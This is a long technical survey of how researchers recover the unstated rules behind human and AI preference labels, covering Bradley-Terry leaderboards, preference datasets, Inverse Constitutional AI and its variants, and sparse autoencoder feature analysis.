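# Comparing the Implicit Rules Behind Preference Labels Across Annotator Groups and Models

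## Preference labels and what they leave unstated

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. The annotator may be a paid worker, a visitor to a website or another AI model. Companies that build chatbots collect hundreds of thousands of these labels because many requests have no correct answer to check a response against. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is good, for example, but almost anyone can say which of two letters they prefer. The label usually doesn't include the annotator's reason. Several research groups therefore try to recover rules that would reproduce annotators' choices, and to compare those rules between groups of people, between people and AI models, and between datasets.

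### One label, many possible rules

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released a preference dataset called Community Alignment. In one of its pairs, which Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) reprint in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a user wanted fashion inspiration for a formal event. One response proposed a classic black tuxedo with a white shirt and a bow tie. The other put sustainability first and suggested renting an outfit or looking in thrift shops. The annotator chose the tuxedo. Any of these rules would have produced that choice:

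- select the response that names specific clothes;
- select the response that leaves the environment out;
- select the response that answers the question as the user put it;
- select the more conventional advice.

More pairs reduce the number of plausible rules. Another user asked for help building a first website, and the annotator preferred a response that started with the site's purpose and audience to one that started with the environmental impact of web hosting. The rule about clothes doesn't apply here, but the other three still fit. A third user asked what drives the growth of remote work. One response named personal wellbeing, the other environmental concern, and the annotator chose wellbeing. Both responses answer the question, so the third rule can't explain this choice, but the rule about the environment can. Movva and colleagues picked these pairs as illustrations, and three pairs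 prove little. But across the whole dataset, they found that emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points, with length held constant.

People who see the same pair of responses may also choose differently. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response went through a list of factors in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. The annotators disagreed over which was better, and the researchers attributed this to verbosity. A single label on this pair would have recorded a preference for thoroughness or for brevity, depending on the annotator.

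### How labels become models and rankings

Developers use preference labels mainly to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. The usual training method rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the two responses receive rewards a and b, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

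Training adjusts the reward model to make the dataset's labels as probable as possible under this formula. The developer then tunes a chat model to produce responses that earn high rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and tunes the chat model directly on the chosen and rejected responses. With either method, the chat model can learn whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, including things the developer never meant to teach.

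When several annotators have labelled the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, which removes disagreements such as the one over the necklace from the training data. Keeping every label does not solve the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and on all the labels, and both kinds favoured one response about as strongly where annotators had split as where they had agreed.

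Leaderboards use the same formula to rank models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website since renamed LMArena, users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fit one coefficient per model, so a and b now stand for the strength of two models instead of the quality of two responses. Suppose model A has a coefficient of 1.5, model B 0.5 and model C 0. The formula predicts that A beats B in 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 73% of votes, B beats C in 62%, and A beats C in 82%, even if no user has compared A and C. Adding the same amount to all three coefficients changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between them.

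A plain count of wins, though simpler, ignores the strength of the opponents, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out, so a model that met mostly weak opponents would look better than it is. The Arena first used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and now scores models with a rescaled Bradley-Terry coefficient.

None of these calculations shows why A won. A's answers may have been more accurate or better formatted, or A may have complied more often with dubious requests. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, counts this among the main weaknesses of vote-based leaderboards, because annotators weigh many properties at once and the final score doesn't allow their effects to be separated.

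### What a dataset can measure and what its labels express

Movva and colleagues describe the making of a preference dataset as three draws. Write p for the prompt, r₁ and r₂ for the responses and y for the label. Then

Pr(p, r₁, r₂, y) = Pr(p) × Pr(r₁, r₂ | p) × Pr(y | r₁, r₂, p).

The annotator often provides the prompt. One or more language models usually generate the responses, and the annotator then picks one.

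The first two factors determine how the responses in a pair differ before anyone labels them. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are religious, the labels can't show a preference about religion even if annotators care a great deal about it, because no annotator had to choose between a secular response and a religious one. A measurable preference is a way in which a dataset's paired responses differ, so that labels could reveal a preference about it. An expressed preference is a measurable preference that predicts the labels, and it belongs to the third factor. Movva and colleagues found 22 describable differences between responses in Chatbot Arena, but only 7 predicted the votes. In a tenth of the pairs, for example, one response offered several options and the other gave one polished answer, but this difference did not predict which response won.

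Zhang, Milli and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. A developer can learn this from preference labels only if the dataset contains both kinds of reply. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, the researchers found wide differences in the values people preferred in chatbot responses. The 21 language models they tested showed no such spread. When the researchers sampled four responses per prompt independently, the models on average produced at least one response that leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

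When a rule is absent from a dataset's labels, either the annotators did not care about it or the responses gave them no chance to show that they did. Differences between datasets need the same caution. Community Alignment and PRISM, an earlier dataset, gave annotators the same instruction for starting conversations about values. Yet Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ largely in whether the model engages with a sensitive subject, while Community Alignment's differ largely in what the advice contains. They attribute this contrast to how each team generated responses, so annotators with identical preferences would produce labels that imply different rules in the two datasets.

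### Rules, reasons, guidelines and causes

An implicit rule is a regularity that predicts an annotator's labels, whether or not the annotator had it in mind. A principle is an implicit rule written as an instruction, such as "select the more concise response", and is judged only by whether it predicts the labels.

Annotators' own explanations provide a different kind of evidence. In Community Alignment, annotators explained 44% of the comparisons in writing. One of them, choosing between plans for a bicycle tour, wrote that a list made the route easier to follow. The method of Movva and colleagues, which does not use the explanations, had also identified the list format as a feature of that pair. Over 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of explanations matched at least one of the four features that the method found in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four features drawn at random from the rest. The match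 is incomplete because explanations are often short and people are not good at reporting why they chose something.

The reasons people give for their preferences also depend on when they are asked. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality, fluency and creativity before they talked to any model. After each conversation, participants rated how much the same qualities had influenced their actual choice. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. The researchers think this may be due to the particular conversations, the models or the design of the task.

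An implicit rule describes what annotators rewarded in practice, as distinct from what they should have rewarded under the labelling guidelines. Some projects issue no guidelines on quality. Kirk and colleagues deliberately omitted them to collect subjective views, and Chiang and colleagues doubted they could hold a large crowd of users to one grading scheme.

A rule can predict annotators' choices without being the reason for them. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is a poor explanation for the tuxedo choice. Movva and colleagues argue that sustainability was probably just irrelevant in those conversations. The rule "avoid mentioning sustainability" still predicts the labels, so a chat model trained on them could learn it and apply it where sustainability matters.

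### Constitutional AI and its inverse

An AI annotator is a language model that receives a prompt, two responses and an instruction, and picks one of the responses. Researchers also call this "LLM-as-a-judge". It costs far less than paying people, but Findeis cites evidence that AI annotators are sensitive to the order of the responses and favour text that their own underlying model generated.

In constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, developers write a short list of principles, called the constitution, and an AI model applies it to give feedback that the developers use for training. Rule inference works in reverse, starting from labels and looking for a constitution under which an AI annotator would have given the same ones. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) named this reversed problem in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. It is harder than writing a constitution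 because a set of labels is compatible with many constitutions, just as the choice of the tuxedo was compatible with at least four rules.

### The datasets

Seven datasets come up again and again in this research.

- *Chatbot Arena (LMArena).* Anyone can type a prompt on a free website, read the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one, or press "tie" or "both are bad". By January 2024 Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models.
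- *PRISM.* Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, for conversations with 21 models, many of them about personal values or controversial subjects. Participants rated up to four responses at a time on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and researchers turn these ratings into pairs. The models had instructions to stay within 50 words, to keep length from swaying the ratings.
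- *MultiPref.* The 10,461 pairs carry four labels each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two come from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Annotators say which chatbot response they prefer, if either, and whether it is clearly or only slightly better. Most prompts are real user requests.
- *AlpacaEval.* Four people compared the two model responses in each of 648 pairs. The prompts come from synthetic instruction datasets. Annotators agree with one another 65.7% of the time, a figure to remember when a method reproduces such labels imperfectly.
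- *HH-RLHF.* Anthropic's dataset, whose initials stand for "helpful" and "harmless", holds 169,352 comparisons of responses from the company's own models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues count 115 annotators and Chiang and colleagues 143. The published data do not show who gave which label.
- *Community Alignment.* Paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 3,603 in all, chose the best of four responses. A language model wrote most of the opening responses under an instruction to make them diverse. Two thirds of the 233,319 comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts.
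- *Reddit (Stanford Human Preferences).* Nobody asked these annotators to compare anything. The responses are comments that people wrote under a post, and the label comes from upvotes. Movva and colleagues keep a pair only if the preferred comment has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other.

### Early findings, one bias at a time

Researchers first looked into unstated rules because they suspected particular faults. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave human annotators outputs generated to vary in assertiveness and complexity. The annotators preferred the assertive outputs, and assertiveness also distorted their judgement of errors. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factuality and inconsistency. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes a model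 disproportionately more assertive.

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write answers of about 100 words, some correct and some with a deliberate minor factual error, such as a made-up name or a wrong number. Human annotators sometimes valued correct grammar over factual accuracy. The study also found a preference for longer answers, which other researchers soon reported in AI annotators.

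These experiments established that annotators reward properties nobody asked them to reward. They were less useful for finding out which preferences an existing dataset contains. As Findeis and colleagues observe, the tests needed either specially collected data, such as answers with planted errors, or a property that a program can easily measure, such as length. Tone and evasiveness are harder to measure. Longer answers also tend to be more detailed and more heavily formatted, so a test for length alone may attribute to length an effect caused by headings. Finally, researchers have to suspect a bias before they can test for it. A list of likely biases drawn up in 2023 would have included length and flattery, but probably not mentions of thrift shops.

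## Writing principles from labels with Inverse Constitutional AI

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) does not require anyone to suspect a bias in advance. A language model reads labelled pairs and proposes rules, and the algorithm keeps the rules that predict the labels. Findeis and colleagues treat this as compression: hundreds of labels go into a handful of sentences, from which a language model should be able to recover the labels. In symbols, they look for

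arg max over c of agreement(pₒ, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n.

Here c is a constitution, pₒ is the set of original labels, M is a language model, and p_M(c) is the set of labels that M gives when it follows c. Agreement, also called reconstruction accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the two sets of labels match. If M reproduces 45 of 60 labels, agreement is 75%.

The constitution may contain at most n principles. Without that limit, it could contain a very specific rule for each pair and reproduce every label without explaining them. The score also depends on the model M, so a constitution that works with one model may fail with another.

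There are too many possible constitutions to test them all. In one study, Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidate principles, enough to form about 83 billion different lists of five. Their algorithm therefore scores candidates one at a time and keeps the best. This takes far less computation than testing every list, but it doesn't guarantee the best one.

### The five steps

In an invented example, a library has 20 pairs of chatbot answers, each with one label, and wants a constitution of two principles. In one pair, a visitor asked when the library closes on Saturday. The annotator preferred "At 5 pm" to a cheerful paragraph that thanked the visitor for asking, listed the whole week's opening hours and ended with good wishes for the weekend.

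In step 1, a language model generates candidate rules. It sees one pair at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and suggests rules of at most ten words that might explain that choice. Each rule begins "Select the response that". By default the model is given two prompts, a neutral one and one that tells it the annotator was looking for bad responses and asks for rules that name a bad property. Findeis and colleagues used both because annotators may well reward something that sounds like a fault, and a single prompt rarely produced both kinds of rule. For the Saturday question, the neutral prompt might produce "is concise" and "answers the question directly", and the other prompt "lacks warmth" and "omits useful details". With four rules per pair, this step produces 80 candidates.

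Many of the 80 candidates will be near-duplicates, such as "is concise", "is brief" and "gets to the point". Step 2 converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together, and sorts the embeddings into k clusters. Step 3 randomly keeps one candidate from each cluster. A larger k leaves more candidates for the later steps to process, but if k is too small, a good principle may share a cluster with an unrelated one and be dropped before the test. The library uses k = 5.

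Step 4 tests the survivors. A language model now reads each pair without the label and reports, for every principle, whether it favours the first response, favours the second or does not apply. A model in this role is a rater model. It judges several principles per request to save money, although its answer on one principle could then influence its answer on the next. The algorithm compares these votes with the labels:

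| Select the response that... | Correct | Incorrect | Does not apply | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is concise | 13 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| lacks warmth | 9 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| answers the question directly | 7 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| gives a closing time | 1 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| omits useful details | 8 | 10 | 2 | −2 |

Coverage is the share of pairs in which a principle favors one response, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which that response matches the annotator's choice. "Is concise" favors one response in 18 of 20 pairs, for a coverage of 90%, and matches the annotator's choice in 13 of those 18, for an accuracy of 72%.

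Step 5 removes principles that do not help to reproduce the labels, such as "omits useful details". It also removes principles that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, such as "gives a closing time", which is correct on the only pair it applies to but is unlikely to be of much use elsewhere. The algorithm then ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n. The library's constitution is "select the response that is concise" and "select the response that lacks warmth".

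"Lacks warmth" is the more accurate of the two, at 75%, but ranks second because it applies to fewer pairs. A principle's strength is its net count divided by the total number of pairs. Strength runs from −1 to 1 and equals (2 × accuracy − 1) × coverage. For "is concise", strength is 8/20 = 0.4.

Because the algorithm scores principles separately, it can select two that vote the same way on most pairs. This may be true of the library's first two principles, since warm answers tend to be long. "Answers the question directly" has a lower net count than the second principle, but it would add more to the brevity principle if it were right on the pairs that the brevity principle gets wrong. The algorithm can optionally cluster the top candidates again and take the best from each cluster, but this only removes principles with similar wording, not those with similar votes.

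Findeis and colleagues check a finished constitution by giving it to an AI annotator, the executor, and telling it to follow the rules where they apply and otherwise choose at random. They compare the executor with a default annotator, which has no constitution and picks the better response. The executor has some leeway because short rules can be ambiguous or contradict one another. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) focuses on such difficulties.

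### Labels with known rules

Findeis and colleagues first tested the algorithm on labels that followed rules they had chosen. They built three datasets of 30 pairs, with ten pairs for each of three rules. The orthogonal dataset covered preferences on which a language model should have no settled opinion: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The aligned dataset favored truthful, helpful and polite answers. The unaligned dataset flipped the labels on the same pairs, so a made-up reason why Paris is the capital of the United States was labeled better than the correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote and applied the constitutions. The table shows average agreement with the labels over six runs and includes a default annotator with all its answers reversed.

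| Labels | Default annotator | Default annotator, reversed | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 38% | 62% | 87% |
| Aligned | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| Unaligned | 0% | 100% | 84% |

These figures come from testing the constitutions on the same 30 pairs that produced them, so they show that a short list can store the rules, not that it works on new pairs. PairRM, a small reward model, reached 100% on all three datasets after fine-tuning on the same pairs, but it stores what it learned in 400 million parameters, which people cannot read as rules.

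Three rules generated the orthogonal labels, but three principles were not quite enough to recover them. Agreement rose from 52% with one principle to 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. A longer list can still cover all three rules if one principle is vague or duplicates another. Findeis and colleagues chose a list of five principles.

The paper says the orthogonal labels favour green, but they probably favour blue. The best constitution for these labels favours cats and lemon, as it should, but two of its five principles favour blue, and so does one in the median constitution. If the labels favoured green, a constitution that favoured blue should have got most of the ten colour pairs wrong and scored little more than 67%, but the best run scored 97%.

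### Why flip the labels?

The second test used human preferences from AlpacaEval, with the majority's choice as the label for each pair. Findeis and colleagues used 65 pairs to generate a constitution and another 65 to test it, and they repeated the procedure six times. GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, wrote the constitutions.

On the original labels, following a constitution did not consistently improve agreement with the majority. GPT-4o agreed on 73% of test pairs when it used its own judgement and 68% when it followed a constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement rose from 65% to 67% with a constitution.

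The principles may still have been right. Companies had already trained both models on human preferences much like the ones in AlpacaEval, so the default annotator had already learned most of the relevant rules. Five short principles could add little, and could distract the model from considerations they left out. This also makes the score hard to interpret. A model that already judges well will score about 70% with an excellent list, and perhaps also with a list of platitudes, because it can use its own judgement wherever the list is vague. Scores also can't rise much above 70%, because AlpacaEval's annotators often disagree with one another.

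The researchers reversed every label, so that the response most people had rejected counted as preferred. GPT-4o, the executor, matched only 27% of these labels on its own and 66% with a constitution. Its own preferences cannot explain the 39-point gain, because they mostly conflicted with the reversed labels. An adapted version of PopAlign, in which the model generates principles for each pair without seeing a label, reached only 30%, so the gain depended on deriving the principles from the labels.

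On all 648 pairs, split evenly between writing and testing, the gap was smaller but still wide: 61% with a constitution against 34% without.

The flipped labels show that a constitution can override the executor's preferences, but they are weaker evidence that each principle describes something specific about the labels. Reversing every answer of the default annotator gives 72% on the small test, which beats the constitution, so the single instruction "choose the worse response" might do as well as five carefully chosen principles. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles that go against the model's preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", which then opposes the model's usual choices even on pairs that no principle covers. The orthogonal labels are better evidence that the principles are specific, because reversing the default annotator gets only 62% of them right and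 the constitution gets 87%.

The text of the constitutions is informative even where the score is not. On the original AlpacaEval labels, both the best and the median constitution begin with "Select the response that includes redundant information", and the median one continues with "is overly verbose and repetitive". Probably no annotator meant to reward repetition, but longer answers won often enough for the rule to pass the test. The model could propose such a rule because of the prompt that asks for bad properties.

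### Which steps matter, and which models can use the result

Findeis and colleagues removed or changed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributes. The table shows agreement with the labels, using GPT-3.5-Turbo on the three synthetic datasets and GPT-4o on AlpacaEval.

| Version | Orthogonal | Aligned | Unaligned | AlpacaEval, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 87% | 92% | 84% | 66% |
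| One neutral prompt, one principle per pair | 82% | 89% | 63% | 66% |
| Five pairs per prompt | 83% | 98% | 69% | 72% |
| No removal of duplicates | 80% | 94% | 84% | 70% |
| No testing or filtering | 52% | 69% | 31% | 41% |

Testing the principles against the labels is the most important step. When the researchers instead picked principles at random from the clusters, performance fell on every dataset, and the annotator did worse than chance on both sets of reversed labels. A language model's first guesses about why someone chose a response are evidently unreliable until they are ranked by how well they match the labels.

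The other changes are harder to interpret because results often varied by ten percentage points between runs, and sometimes by thirty. Removing duplicates seems to help on the orthogonal labels, where five principles must cover three unrelated rules, and to slightly hurt results on the flipped AlpacaEval labels. Findeis and colleagues suggest that repeating a principle may help get a model to follow it when the model tends not to. One passage in their discussion reports the effect on the orthogonal and aligned labels the wrong way round, so the table follows their figures. They still recommend removing duplicates because it makes the algorithm cheaper to run and the constitution easier to read.

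Findeis and colleagues tested whether a constitution captures more than the quirks of the model that wrote it. They gave two of Anthropic's models the GPT-4o constitution that had done best on the flipped training labels. Claude 3 Opus's reconstruction accuracy rose from 24% to 59% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 37% to 60%, while GPT-4o reached 70%. So most of the content carried over, though this was one constitution on one dataset. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved only from 36% to 39% on flipped labels when it used GPT-4o's constitutions. Low accuracy can thus come from a bad constitution or from a model that is poor at applying it.

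A model can also use a constitution to label new data. GPT-4o-mini wrote constitutions from 100 pairs in each of the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF, then applied them to 1,000 further pairs. The constitutions outperformed the default annotator on the half they came from but did not transfer well to the other. All the harmless constitutions contained a principle against promoting illegal acts, while the helpful ones often concerned a helpful tone and engagement with the user. Findeis and colleagues also wrote separate constitutions for individual users and for regional groups. One run on the small AlpacaEval sample cost about $2.20.

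### Clustering the pairs instead of the principles

Kostolansky (2024) independently studied the same problem in an MIT master's thesis also called *Inverse Constitutional AI*, but reversed the order of the steps. Kostolansky first clusters the preference pairs, in the hope of grouping those labelled for the same reason, and then asks a language model for the principle behind each cluster.

This depends on an embedding that captures the preference and not just the text. Kostolansky tried two methods. The first embeds a single text containing the conversation, both responses, a mark showing the annotator's choice, and a request to describe the principle. The second embeds the conversation once with the chosen response and once with the rejected response, then subtracts the second embedding from the first. This should cancel what the two have in common and leave a direction from rejected to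 chosen.

For each cluster, GPT-4 Turbo read ten pairs and wrote principles, and GPT-3.5-Turbo then used them to label 30 other pairs from the same cluster. On 5,000 pairs from the harmless half of HH-RLHF, average accuracy ranged from 52% to 68%, depending on the settings. The best single cluster reached 83% (25 of 30 pairs). One high score is not surprising with so few pairs per cluster and many clusters.

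The clusters grouped conversations by topic, regardless of what the annotator had rewarded. Kostolansky confirmed this by having a model relabel 10,000 pairs, half under a rule that favours the less harmful response and half under a rule that favours the more helpful one. If the clusters had followed the rules, some would have contained mostly pairs labelled under one rule, but nearly all contained about half of each. This was partly because the two rules often pick the same response. But Kostolansky concluded that the clustering approach itself had failed, and proposed writing a principle for each pair first and then clustering the principles, which is the order Findeis and colleagues use.

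Other researchers have changed the steps but kept their order. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) refines how the algorithm generates, embeds and clusters principles. In a follow-up that Findeis and colleagues describe, Kostolansky and Manyika start from a seed constitution and repeatedly rewrite its principles. They score a principle by the probability that a model assigns to the correct label. This is a finer measure than a yes-or-no vote, but the probabilities are unavailable for some commercial models.

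### Starting from the annotators' own reasons

In all these versions a language model guesses why the annotator chose a response. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) shows how such a guess can go wrong. A user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response said that it didn't speak that language and asked the user to rephrase in English. The annotator preferred the other response, which was longer, named the two words it could not understand and asked for context. A model that saw only the label might well propose "select the more detailed response". In the written explanation, the annotator called the first response a little snarky and its request for English dismissive, and didn't mention detail.

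Bell and colleagues therefore built Grounded Constitutional AI, which starts from such explanations. They used HelpSteer2, whose annotators justified their choices in writing. A language model turns each justification into general principles, and the rest of the procedure resembles ICAI with a few fixes. The clustering merges principles whose similarity exceeds a set threshold, so nobody has to guess the number of clusters. A language model summarises the five most central principles of each cluster, whereas ICAI picks one principle at random. A principle's score is its number of correct votes divided by nine more than the number of pairs it applies to. A principle with one correct vote on one pair scores 1/10, and one with 70 correct votes on 100 pairs scores 70/109, or 0.64. Like ICAI's 10% threshold, the added nine counts against principles that apply to few pairs, but it does so gradually.

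Five of the constitution's ten principles come from these labels. The other five come from the PRISM survey, in which people who had not yet talked to an AI wrote down what rules one should follow. Bell and colleagues added them because labels rarely reveal a preference that current models already satisfy, such as an objection to abuse. Words related to fairness appear in 11.5% of the PRISM statements and 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 justifications. For words related to tone, the figures are 25.5% and 3.6%.

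To measure the gain, Bell and colleagues ran ICAI on the same HelpSteer2 data and showed both constitutions to 51 people. Of these, 41 preferred the grounded one for themselves, and 40 preferred it as a rule for AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 favored the grounded constitution, 2 favored the ICAI one, and 6 rated them equal. But 50 other people, who rated the principles one at a time without seeing the full lists, showed no significant preference for either set. Their ratings clearly differed only on fairness, where the ICAI principles scored higher.

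Bell and colleagues take this as a sign that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that the PRISM statements bring in safety, ethics and fairness. All 70 answers that mentioned one of these subjects as a reason favoured the grounded constitution. People who see both lists will notice that one leaves out ethics, which they would have no reason to notice when rating a single principle about clarity.

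The vote therefore can't show whether written reasons lead to better inferred rules. It measures which list people would like an AI to follow, and they could prefer a list that predicts none of the labels. A direct test would be to write principles from the same pairs with and without the justifications, then compare how well each set predicts new labels. For now, the case for using reasons is based on a few persuasive examples like the flurk. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that reasons don't narrow the possible constitutions down to one.

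They also fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on each constitution. The two versions performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and social bias. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of responses from the model trained on the grounded constitution and in 37% from the model trained on the constitution made only from HelpSteer2 labels. Those labels seldom concern danger, so the second constitution gave little guidance on such prompts.

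### Generating rival explanations

Most datasets contain no written reasons for their labels, so in *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) try to improve the guesses at those reasons. They argue that a single pass over a pair of responses misses much of what goes into a complex decision, so they have a language model stage a debate between several personas, each with its own account of why the chosen response won. The algorithm then distils principles from these competing accounts. The principles are applied by two kinds of judge, a language model and a decision tree, an explicit sequence of tests that anyone can follow by hand.

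The evaluation used two collections of preferences about creative work, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench. Averaged over the tasks, the method predicted preferences better than both other principle-based methods and prompts that ask a model to deliberate before choosing. Creative writing is a sensible test because one reader may choose a story for its ending and another for its jokes. Language models acting as annotators also preferred the resulting constitutions, but that is weak evidence of what people would prefer. The debate widens the pool of candidate principles but adds no information about what the annotator thought, so the method depends on testing against the labels as much as the original does.

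*From Weights to Words* (2026) also widens the pool of candidates by generating reasons for choosing either option in a pair. It prompts a language model to imagine a large and diverse group of people choosing between the two options, and to write several short preferences that would lead someone to each. ICAI tells the model which response won and has it explain only that result, so an argument for the losing response becomes a candidate only if another pair suggests it. *From Weights to Words* also requires preferences that would apply to other choices. "Preference for satirical, irreverent humor" is acceptable, but "It has better acting" is not, because it judges a film's quality instead of describing someone's taste.

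## Finding features of preferred responses with sparse autoencoders

Inverse Constitutional AI prompts a language model to explain why an annotator might have chosen a response, so it can only test rules that the model suggests. Movva and colleagues' method, WIMHF (*What's In My Human Feedback?*), takes its candidates from the responses themselves. It finds recurring differences between paired responses, has a language model name each one, and then checks which of them predict the labels. The named differences are the dataset's measurable preferences, and those that predict the labels are its expressed preferences. The first two steps don't need labels, so a team building a dataset could run them before paying annotators.

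### From two texts to a few features

WIMHF starts from embeddings, the lists of numbers that ICAI also uses to group similar principles. Movva and colleagues use an OpenAI model to turn each response in a pair into a list of 1,536 numbers, then subtract one list from the other. In the tuxedo pair from Community Alignment, the subtraction removes much of the shared advice on formal clothes and leaves differences such as the mention of thrift shops.

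These 1,536 numbers mean little to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that describes each list as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. Its encoder computes a value for every feature and sets all but the largest to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from the values that are left. In symbols, with d for the difference between the two embeddings,

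z = TopK(W₁(d − b)) and d̂ = W₂z + b.

Here z holds the feature values, TopK keeps only the largest of them, and d̂ is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b to bring d̂ as close to d as possible. Because TopK keeps so few values, the network has to learn patterns that are useful across many pairs. Training doesn't need the preference labels, so it can use even tied pairs.

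WIMHF uses 32 features, of which about four are active (nonzero) in an average pair. This average is set over a whole batch, so a pair of very different responses can have more than four active features and a pair of similar ones fewer. Autoencoders for studying the inside of language models need tens of thousands of features, but paired responses seem to differ in far fewer ways. When Movva and colleagues increased the number of features from 32 to 128, the number of distinct, well-named features they found on Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72. Across the datasets, the additional features did not improve the prediction of labels.

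In most sparse autoencoders, a feature's value can't be negative. WIMHF allows negative values, so the sign shows which response has more of the feature. For example, a sustainability feature is positive for the tuxedo pair if the thrift-shop response comes first and negative if it comes second. When negative values weren't allowed, the network tended to learn each feature twice, once for each position.

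Kostolansky also subtracted embeddings, but assigned each pair to a single cluster, and the clusters corresponded to conversation topics. A sparse autoencoder can give one pair several features, such as one for list format and another for attention to sustainability. Some features still concern topics, such as abortion in PRISM and food in Community Alignment.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

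To name a feature, Movva and colleagues draw five pairs from the 5% with the largest values for that feature and ask GPT-5 what distinguishes the two responses in every pair. The answer might be "emphasizes environmental sustainability and eco-friendly options". They repeat this with five different samples and keep the name with the highest fidelity.

Fidelity measures how well a name matches its feature. A rater model, GPT-5-mini, uses the name to label 300 response pairs that the naming step did not use. It labels a pair +1 if the name fits the first response better, −1 if it fits the second better, and 0 if it fits neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's values. The analysis excludes features whose correlation is not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

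An average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed across seven datasets. Movva and colleagues put two simpler sets of 32 features through the same procedure. An average of 12.7 passed when they used the 32 embedding dimensions that vary most, and 4.9 passed when they used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) found a similar gap on 27,734 pairs from three datasets, with 18 nameable features from the autoencoder and 4 from PCA.

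The fidelity test is not very demanding, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs. The average was 0.33, which leaves nearly nine tenths of the variation in a feature's values unexplained, partly because the rater has only three possible answers. Movva and colleagues accept that a short name rarely captures everything a feature responds to, so they treat names as a starting point and recommend reading pairs across the whole range of a feature's values. On HH-RLHF, for example, responses with the feature "explicitly mentions children" tend to win, but the reason isn't clear from the name alone.

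The features seem fairly stable. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with another random seed, and again with another embedding model, they got features with similar names. However, they give a handful of matched examples as evidence and report no overall rate of agreement.

### From a coefficient to a win rate

The last step brings in the labels. For each named feature, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

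Pr(first response preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses, and α is a constant. The function σ, which is also used in the Bradley-Terry formula, turns any number into a probability. Without the length term, the effect of length could be wrongly attributed to a feature such as "provides detailed explanations".

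Movva and colleagues rescale z and ℓ to a standard deviation of 1, which makes the coefficients of different features comparable. Raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by exp(β). (They write "log-odds", but the formula implies odds.) For sustainability on Community Alignment, the average β across annotators was −0.28, so a one-standard-deviation increase multiplies the odds by 0.76 and lowers an even chance of winning to 43%.

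They also report a more intuitive figure, the change in win rate. For this they set aside the pairs in which the feature is zero. In the rest they replace z with 1 if the first response has more of the feature and 0 if the second has more, and fit the regression again. The change in win rate is the average, over these pairs, of

σ(α + β + γ·ℓ) − σ(α + γ·ℓ).

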